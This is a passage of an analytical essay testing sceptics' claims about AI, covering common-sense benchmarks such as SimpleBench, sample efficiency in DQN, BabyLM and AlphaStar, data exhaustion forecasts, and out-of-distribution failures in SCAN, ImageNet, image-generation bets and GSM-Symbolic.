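Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he insisted that there had been "zero qualitative change", because the models still lacked an inner model of the world. The remaining disagreement was therefore about something that neither his questions nor Alexander's could measure.

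### The pushed table

Marcus recalls in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that in 2019 LeCun dismissed the GPT-2 failures as being only about mathematics, which nobody had trained the model to do. But in the 2022 interview, LeCun gave his own example, that an object on a table moves with it when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a system trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was "GPT 5000".

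This barrier claim was clear, but it was wrong. OpenAI's chatbots could answer the question by the following year. The interview itself had put the fact in writing by then, so a fair test should change the details. For example, it could ask what happens to a cup when someone slides the tray it is standing on, which chatbots can also answer.

LeCun's argument depends on the assumptions that nobody has written the fact down and that a model can learn only what somebody has written down. The second assumption is weaker. Novelists rarely explain that things on a table move with it, but they often describe people carrying trays, bumping into tables and spilling drinks. A model will predict such passages better if it learns the regularity behind them. Bar-Hillel had made much the same mistake when he assumed that a machine could have only the knowledge that people explicitly gave it.

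In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun restated the general point that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world, not from language. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that a machine must learn the same way, and that claim is hard to test without a prediction like the one about the table.

### Trick questions in 2026

The best-documented recent test of common sense is SimpleBench, by Philip, the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained. He originally said in *Simple Bench* that people could score over 90% on it, while the leading LLMs got less than 50%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them deliberate tricks. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

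Nine people who answered some of the SimpleBench questions averaged 83.7%, well below the original figure. Of the first models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 41.7%. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. In June 2026 Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reported 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Tabbit (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% by 20 September.

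The exact moment when a model overtook the nine people doesn't mean much. They answered 25 questions each, 225 in all, which leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between them. The best models are now roughly level with these people, and may have been since June. The questions are also unrepresentative, because Philip wanted ones that were easy for people but hard for the models of the time, so a model's 13% error rate on them does not carry over to ordinary questions.

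On written questions about the physical world, the best models no longer clearly trail ordinary people, but these questions don't test whether a system can act in that world. LeCun said in 2022 that even the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons. A cat shows its common sense by jumping and landing, so no written test can settle that comparison. LeCun's evidence in October 2026, that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, is also about acting.

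### Testing for silly mistakes

A sceptic can always say that a model will make some silly mistake. Taken literally, this means that every model gets at least one easy question wrong. No test can refute that, because the failure may lie in a question nobody has asked yet. The claim is also true of people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's.

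One prediction market, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, made the claim more testable by adding a date and a comparison with people. It resolves "yes" if, at the end of 2026, there is still a simple text task that most people could do with suitable instruction but that the top LLMs cannot do reliably. At one point traders put the chance of a "yes" at 64%. But one peculiar task would be enough for that result, and it would be very weak evidence of how often the models fail in practice.

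An error rate would be more informative. To measure it, people would write, say, 500 questions after the model's release, to keep them out of its training data, and finalise them before seeing any model's answers. They should draw the topics at random from everyday life, as the WinoGrande team did with how-to articles. Kocijan and colleagues noticed that the original Winograd schemas hardly touched on crafts, farming or what people know about each other's beliefs, so even a perfect score would have left much of common sense untested.

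Adults should answer the same questions as the models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examined a claim that LLMs lag behind people at understanding simple statements. It argues that the earlier work overestimated the people and underestimated the models, and that people and the weaker models struggled with the same kind of question.

Suppose the people get 5% of the 500 questions wrong and the model gets 2% wrong. That is 25 mistakes against 10, a gap that would rarely arise by luck. The model would have shown better common sense than the people on questions of this kind, even if its 10 mistakes were funny. If it made no mistakes, we could conclude only that its true error rate was probably below about 0.6%. That might be good enough for a chatbot but not for a self-driving car, which makes many such judgements on every trip.

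The claim that new failures remain easy to find needs a different measure, because Marcus and Davis search for weak points rather than picking questions at random. An expert could count how many questions they have to try before finding one that the model fails and at least nine in ten people get right. If that number rose from five to 500, failures would still exist but would no longer be easy to find. Marcus and Davis published all of their roughly 150 GPT-3 examples, including the successes, which gives a rough baseline for 2020.

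## The claim that machines need too much data

Chatbots got their everyday knowledge by training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Some sceptics think the need for so much data will hold AI back.

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. To measure it, we fix a score and count the examples, words or hours of practice a learner needs to reach it. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

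The result depends on where we start counting. Suppose a student and an LLM learn to translate a language new to them equally well, each from a grammar book, and the LLM has already processed 100 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, provides the estimates for the student below.

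| What counts as experience | Student | LLM | How much more the LLM needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the material for the new task | One book | One book | No more |
| All earlier language as well | About 200 million words | About 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 times |
| Sight, hearing and other senses as well | Perhaps 100 billion tokens' worth | About 100 trillion tokens | 1,000 times |
| Evolution as well | No agreed figure | About 100 trillion tokens | Unknown |

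Some people argue that evolution gives a baby the results of hundreds of millions of years of learning. The essay replies that the human genome is far too small to hold anything like the weights of a trained model. It has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. So evolution can't have passed down the equivalent of pretraining, but it may have passed down a very good way of learning. That would explain why people need less data than models do, but the difference would remain. The essay also gives little weight to data from the senses, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This argument is weaker, since a blind person can still hear and touch things.

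### From slow learning to a barrier

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues discussed DQN, a DeepMind neural network that had learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional games tester it was compared with had practised for about two. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, DQN still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester. Lake and colleagues thought that to learn faster, a machine would need some of what infants start with, such as basic expectations about objects and other people's goals. Their claim was therefore of the "not without a new idea" kind, rather than a claim that machines would always be slow.

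In 2018, Marcus used an invented word to illustrate his complaint that deep learning was data hungry. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21, you know at once whether you have any. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from such verbal definitions, and that it worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of training examples.

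Neither paper gave a date. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000. It argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that scaling cannot make up for slow learning. Part of this is true by definition, because a system that could do every job but learned slowly would not count as AGI in the post's sense.

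The post acknowledges that data efficiency has improved over the past decade, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap with people in the next decade. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from the same month, lists data efficiency among six unsolved problems and claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. The second claim is much easier to refute, because any progress on any of the six problems would disprove it.

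### Centuries of practice

The forum post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which reached the game's top league in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then, by the post's count, played against itself for 60,000 years. The post deliberately overestimates a human professional's practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of continuous play. AlphaStar still needed more than 2,500 times as much.

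When DeepMind announced an earlier version in January 2019, it gave a much smaller number, up to 200 years of play for each agent. The 60,000 years may cover the whole league of agents that trained against one another. The machine needed only about nine times as much practice if we compare 200 years with 23, but more than 50,000 times as much if we compare 60,000 years with a more realistic 10,000 hours. Anyone who bases a claim on such a ratio has to specify whose practice they are counting.

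OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, went through about 45,000 years of games before it beat the world champions in April 2019. If each champion had played for 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, the program had played about 20,000 times as much. Those 45,000 years took only ten months because OpenAI ran many copies of the game at once. Slow learning made the program expensive, but it still played extremely well, although the matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI could give it this much practice because a computer can run a game as often as anyone likes, whereas nobody can repeat medical treatment or construction work that way.

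### Handwriting and two hours of Atari

Lake had already helped to create Omniglot, a test of quick learning released in 2015. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main task, a person or program sees one example of a new character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People got 4.5% wrong. A program by Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum got 3.3% wrong, and an ordinary neural network for images got 13.5% wrong. The program had an advantage because it was built on the idea that people draw characters with pen strokes. So a machine matched people as soon as the test came out, but it was still unclear whether a neural network could do so without having that idea built in.

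In a progress report three years later, the same researchers described notable progress on this task but said that many teams had made it easier. Some trained on more alphabets, and some drew the 20 options from different alphabets, which made them look less alike. Under the original rules, the best new model still got about 7% wrong. There had been less progress on Omniglot's other four tasks, which include drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters that would suit an alphabet. All five tasks were in the original paper, so the researchers were not changing their claim when they pointed to the other four.

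The Atari gap closed further. In 2019 researchers proposed a test on 26 games that allows a program 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. They calculate the score as

(program − random play) / (human tester − random play),

so that 100% means doing as well as the tester. In 2021 EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, achieved a median score of 109%. It came close to DQN's results with one five-hundredth of the practice, by learning a model of each game and using it to plan ahead. Lake and colleagues had recommended giving machines models of the world, but EfficientZero learned its own, without built-in expectations about objects.

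EfficientZero still did very badly at Frostbite, scoring about 300 points compared with the tester's 4,300. The 26 games were also ones that existing programs could learn given enough time, so the median probably overstates its ability. But a claim made in 2017 that neural networks could not learn a typical Atari game in two hours would have been proved wrong within five years.

### A child's ration of words

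Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year. Since 2023, the BabyLM contests have challenged researchers to train language models on a similar amount, with limits of 100 million words in the main division and 10 million in a smaller one. One test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the correct sentence about 89% of the time.

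*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 winner, trained on 100 million words, scored 85%, while Meta's Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, scored 84%. Another 2023 entry scored 86%. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the next year's winner, GPT-BERT, scored 86.1% by learning both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks.

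These models had trained on their small datasets many times over, which the early rules did not limit. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times has still read only one article, but has had 10,000 words of exposure. In 2025 the organisers capped total exposure at a billion words in the main division. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) shows that no entry in that division beat GPT-BERT, retrained under the new rule, on the language tasks. The 2026 contest added Dutch and Chinese in a multilingual division, where the best English score on BLiMP was 80.75% on 6 May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

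BLiMP is also fairly easy. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best contest models with children. By age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. Models trained on up to 50 million words score barely above chance on how English forms questions. They also do about as well when trained on Wikipedia as when trained on transcripts of adults talking to children, which suggests that they learn differently from children. In the 2024 contest, the best model scored 58.4% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50%.

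Neural networks still need more data than children do to learn language. This matters less than it seems to the claim that data is a barrier, because an LLM trained on trillions of words can easily form an English question.

### Learning from the prompt

An LLM can also learn from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included a test much like Marcus's. It defined invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 then used them in sensible sentences. Today's chatbots can easily work out who in a family is a schmister. Marcus had written only that deep learning lacked such a mechanism at the time, and it acquired one within about two years.

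A harder test used Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. Gemini translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials, but it was clearly worse than that person at translating from Kalamang. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in this kind of test comes from the example sentences, not the explanations of grammar.

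This quick learning depends on the slow learning before it. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within the BabyLM limits could not learn reliably from the prompt, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But a developer has to do this training only once and can then use the model for many new tasks. The model loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it or retrains the model.

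*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes a better argument for the sceptics. Even after pretraining, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, and a model may attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a programming language. This comparison leaves out evolution and childhood, so it avoids most of the disputes over the table. However, it does not show that a model needs all those experts to become usable, since companies may be paying for small final gains in reliability.

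### Will the data run out?

A machine that learns inefficiently can still master a task if it has enough data and computing power. Anyone who claims that inefficiency is a barrier therefore also has to claim that data or computing power will run out first, or that valuable tasks offer too few examples.

For ordinary text, the first version is plausible. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. A standard rule is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, so four times the computing power calls for twice the data. After five years at that rate, developers would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

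In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In 2024 they estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They cited new evidence that filtered web pages are as good as carefully chosen texts and that models can read the same text several times. Because they gave both new evidence and a new range of dates, the revision was fair by Lakatos's standards. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the later forecast could well come true.

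Making models bigger would help only a little. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted the error L of language models with

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer has divided the computing power in the best way, the term for model size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. That would save a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, in data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve, since they are thousands to millions of times more efficient.

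The formula describes one way of training, though, and researchers have found others that use data better:

- Repetition works up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly.
- Stronger safeguards against memorising the training text, combined with averaging the predictions of several models, go further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, this matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data, in experiments with 200 million tokens.
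- Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, ran each token through the same layer many times, which adds computation without adding as many weights. With 10 million words, 16 passes worked best and raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 46.2.

All three methods use more computing power so that they need less data. The savings are small compared with a 1,000-fold or greater gap, and nobody knows whether they multiply when the methods are combined.

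Developers can also make new data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but the model must already succeed occasionally to have anything to learn from. The forum post cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the scale-up developers have already made in this kind of training would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If that is right, more computing power alone will not take this training much further, but the estimate assumes that methods stay as inefficient as they are today.

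### Tasks with few examples

The forum post names psychotherapy, closed-door negotiations and obscure factory tools as skills with too few recorded examples. Therapy is a good test case, because privacy keeps nearly all sessions out of the training data. A team at Dartmouth trained a chatbot, Therabot, on conversations it had written itself. In a trial published in March 2025, before the post appeared, the team gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot. Users with depression reported an average drop in symptoms of 51%, a much larger improvement than people on a waiting list did. The trial did not compare Therabot with human therapists. The shortage of recordings did not stop the team from building Therabot, though it took more than 100,000 hours of human work, which supports the view that machines learn inefficiently.

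Some valuable tasks have no examples to train on. No earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, yet Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. One of the forum post's five reasons was that LLMs had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field, which was no longer true by the end of the following year.

A machine that needs enormous amounts of practice may still be worth training, because developers can copy the result. Suppose an apprentice needs 1,000 hours to learn a job and a machine needs 10,000 times as many, or ten million. Spread over a million copies, that is ten hours each. The argument fails if ten million hours of practice are unavailable, even from a simulator, or if the job changes before anyone can collect them.

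The sceptics' premise looks strongest in robotics. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. A person at the controls can make the same arm do useful work, so the hardware cannot be the whole problem.

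### The claim as a curve

"Machines need too much data" becomes testable if we fix a task and a score and record, each year, the smallest amount of data with which any system reaches that score. To close a 2,500-fold gap in ten years, that amount would have to fall by a factor of about 2.2 every year (2,500^(1/10)). The forum post's claim about the next decade implies a slower fall.

The data needed for a task has sometimes fallen faster than that. Between DQN in 2015 and EfficientZero in 2021, the practice needed for similar Atari results fell 500-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year. In grammar, GPT-2 scored about 80% on BLiMP in 2019 after training on several billion words. The winner of BabyLM's smaller division matched that in 2023 with a ten-million-word training set, though it went through the set many times. But the best score with 100 million words has barely changed since 2023, when it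 was 86%. A sceptic and an optimist could each pick the trend that suits them, so they should choose the task before anyone measures it.

Robotics would be a good choice. A third party could pick 20 household tasks that a novice learns to do by remote control in about two hours, and set the passing score at nine successes in ten attempts. Practice time would include all demonstrations and practice for the new task, even in a simulator, but nothing the person or robot learned before the test. If robots start out 2,500 times less efficient than people, they will need about 5,000 hours per task. The claim would be that no robot will reach the passing score on most of the tasks with two hours of practice on each before the end of 2035. One robot that did so would refute the claim. A robot that needed less than 100 hours per task by the end of 2030 would not refute it, but would show that practice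 time was falling fast enough to reach two hours by the deadline.

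## The claim that machines fail outside their training data

A household robot can practise in only a few hundred of the kitchens it might work in. Even a machine with plenty of data is useful only if what it learns carries over to new situations. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples, and many sceptics expect this to hold AI back.

### Outside what?

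In statistics, a distribution gives the probability of each possible example. Suppose a developer draws training examples from a distribution P, and a tester draws test examples from a distribution Q. The test is in-distribution if P and Q are the same, and out-of-distribution if they differ.

The claim that machines fail out-of-distribution can't be falsified until someone specifies the training distribution P, the test distribution Q and how the two may differ. Almost every test differs from the training data somehow, so a sceptic can call almost any failed test out-of-distribution. If the machine passes, the sceptic can say the training data must have covered the test. Some differences would defeat any learner. For example, people would also fail a test that swapped the meanings of "left" and "right" without warning.

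At least four kinds of difference come up in this debate:

- Changed surface features: the same problem with other names, numbers or wording.
- New combinations: familiar parts in an arrangement that the training data did not contain.
- Longer inputs: familiar steps, but more of them.
- New kinds of task: a job unlike any in the training data.

Researchers can also measure how far apart P and Q are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event A:

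TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

People outside the company that built a modern LLM usually can't state its training distribution, P, because developers rarely publish their training data. Even with the data, a search for exact copies of a question would miss paraphrases and practice problems written in the style of a test. So "this was not in the training data" is usually a guess, and researchers who want to be sure train small models on data they control.

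### Learning to jump

The best-known controlled test is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It consists of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

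They were testing an old argument. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" will also understand "jump twice", and that neural networks lack this ability. Lake and Baroni divided the commands in several ways:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
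| "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The total variation distance is 1 in each of the last three rows, because the training data contained no commands of the kind in the test. Yet the scores range from 1.2% to 90.3%, so this measure is of very little use for predicting how hard a shift will be. Lake and Baroni attributed the gap between the last two rows to the other commands the networks were trained on. Turning left is part of many of these, such as "walk left", but the jumping action appeared only with the bare command "jump".

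Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their results might seem trivial, since machine learning has always assumed that training and test data come from the same distribution. They replied that the two sets are quite similar when described by their rules. For example, "twice" means doing something two times, whatever the action is. They concluded that current networks lacked the ability to extract such rules and suggested several remedies, which makes theirs a claim of the "not without a new idea" kind.

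The failure was easier to overcome than the 1.2% score suggests. Once the training data included 32 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 88.4% of the others right. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had already changed the test in their follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), by withholding new arrangements of familiar words instead of a new word. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that recurrent networks generalised better on this version but still did not learn the rules. It also reports that convolutional networks, another design, did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) made substantial progress with a network that handled grammar and word meaning separately.

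In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got an OpenAI model to score at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the one with longer commands. They gave it 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. SCAN had been online for years, so the model may have trained on it. But the same model scored only 16% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, which would be surprising if it had memorised the answers.

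The following year, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in Nature that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Using one of the remedies they had suggested in 2017, they trained a transformer on a stream of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so that it had to work out each meaning from a few examples. The network did about as well as people, who followed the rules only about 81% of the time, and it solved the "jump" split. It still failed when the answers were longer than those in training.

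A critic could correctly object that learning new words had now become part of P. Neural networks may therefore still need training to become systematic, but the stronger claim that they cannot become systematic is false.

### ImageNet, collected twice

Q can differ from P even when people try to make them the same. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used through the 2010s to measure progress in recognising objects. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set of 10,000 photographs, built by repeating the original procedure. The photographs came from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers checked them using the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

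The obvious suspicion was that years of tuning on the same test photographs had inflated the old scores. In that case, newer models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Chance could not explain the drop, because the margin of error for 10,000 photographs is only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones.

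So the re-test showed that the scores depended heavily on small details of how people choose photographs, not that a decade of progress was an illusion. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in that choice. The same year, however, a team including several of the re-test's researchers found that five trained people did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the drop, because it shows that the shift need not lower a person's score.

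### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but mixed up how they fitted together. When Scott Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might get the lipstick. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor thought the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts:

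- a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

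*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025 the bettors would run each prompt ten times on the best generator Alexander could find. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle disagreements.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory because he judged three of the five images from Google's Imagen to be correct, although the model would not generate people and he had to ask for robots instead. Many readers disagreed, so Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its staff judge the images. They accepted only the image of the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

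Forecasters also expected success too early. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that some model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, in 2023, but none did. DALL-E 3 got two prompts right, and Chen complained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. At the end of 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four successes for Google's newer model, while Alexander counted three. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

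If these prompts had been AI-complete, human-level AI would have existed by June 2025, and neither side thought it did. But the bet's terms were easy to meet. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in five would produce at least one correct image in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), and would win the bet about 99% of the time. ChatGPT did much better than the terms required.

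Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that AI had mastered such combinations. He argued that developers could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years. Within an hour he found half a dozen new failures. In one, ChatGPT failed four times in a row on a prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Alexander had also found a prompt that was too hard, in which his fox had a raven on its shoulder, held a basketball and read a newspaper.

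Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and attributed them to limitations inherent in LLMs. His prediction has a date but no measure of "easy". Willison (2026) posted an image in April, made by ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car in pursuit. These systems used to fail at this kind of stacked scene. One good picture does not establish a failure rate, though, and this one also included an unrequested road sign.

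### Smaller kiwis

The mildest shift changes only a problem's details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell sharply for some small models, such as Phi-2 (from 53% to 41%), but barely changed for GPT-4o (from 95% to 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current LLMs "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data.

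Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63% and o1-preview 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild with real understanding would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they reported no scores for schoolchildren.

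The evidence from changed names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of those eight. So Q differed from P in arithmetic as well as in surface features. Mirzadeh and colleagues had conceded that the drops they reported would not be significant under other researchers' statistical assumptions. The re-evaluation did not cover the kiwi result, so that result is unaffected.

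Later models handle irrelevant material better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways. With irrelevant sentences added, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 97%, compared with 98% on the originals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. These scores give more weight to heavily altered problems. The added sentences may have been less misleading than the one about small kiwis, since they had to leave the original numbers alone.

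When a problem rested on an impossible premise, both models pointed this out less than 10% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. The prompt had asked for a final number, which may have discouraged them from objecting. Oddly, the weakest of the four models tested, phi4-mini, did best on these problems, at 47%. All four are well behind the best models of December 2026.

### Reasoning as a mirage

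*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general claim about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. The paper calls such reasoning "a brittle mirage" once a problem falls outside the training distribution.

To control P completely, they trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step. It was right 100% of the time on pairs of operations it had trained on. A model trained on the other three pairs was right 0.01% of the time when it had to apply the second operation twice. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three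 or five letters.

These results are clear, but they come from models trained on almost nothing. Training on only two operations does little to make a model treat them as separate parts that it can rearrange. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on their puzzles and saw similar trends. But they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows the training data of commercial models, so they could not measure how far a question is from that data. They also found that the models quickly learned a previously unseen pair when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. As with "jump", a few examples were enough, although somebody had to supply them.

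The paper includes a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV(P, Q) + a term for sampling luck,

where B is the largest possible error on one example. The theorem guarantees good results when P and Q are close. It does not predict bad ones when they are far apart. Once the distance reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, and no system's error can exceed B anyway.

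The evidence about longer inputs comes from larger models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes tasks that are easy but tedious for people and can be made any size. Every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, failed once the tasks were large enough. But small errors that accumulate over many steps would produce the same failures, as they probably did in Apple's puzzles, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar length mattered.

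### Dark traffic lights

Real deployments give sceptics stronger evidence, because nobody picks Q to suit an argument. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that almost any product encounters an endless variety of situations that its developers did not anticipate. A failure does little harm when the product recommends advertisements, but it can be catastrophic in a hospital or a car. The essay predates today's models, but its point about cars still applies.

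On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could already handle a single dark traffic light, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In doubtful cases, however, the cars sent a request for confirmation to a person. Hundreds of dark lights at once were unfamiliar, and they led to so many simultaneous requests that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

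Not all of this can fairly be blamed on the neural networks, since stopping to ask for help is a sensible response to doubt, and the shortage was partly one of staff. But people kept driving through the same streets with no one to ask. The episode supports the view that rare situations make driverless cars depend on human help, but not that they make the cars unusable, since Waymo already carried paying passengers in several cities.

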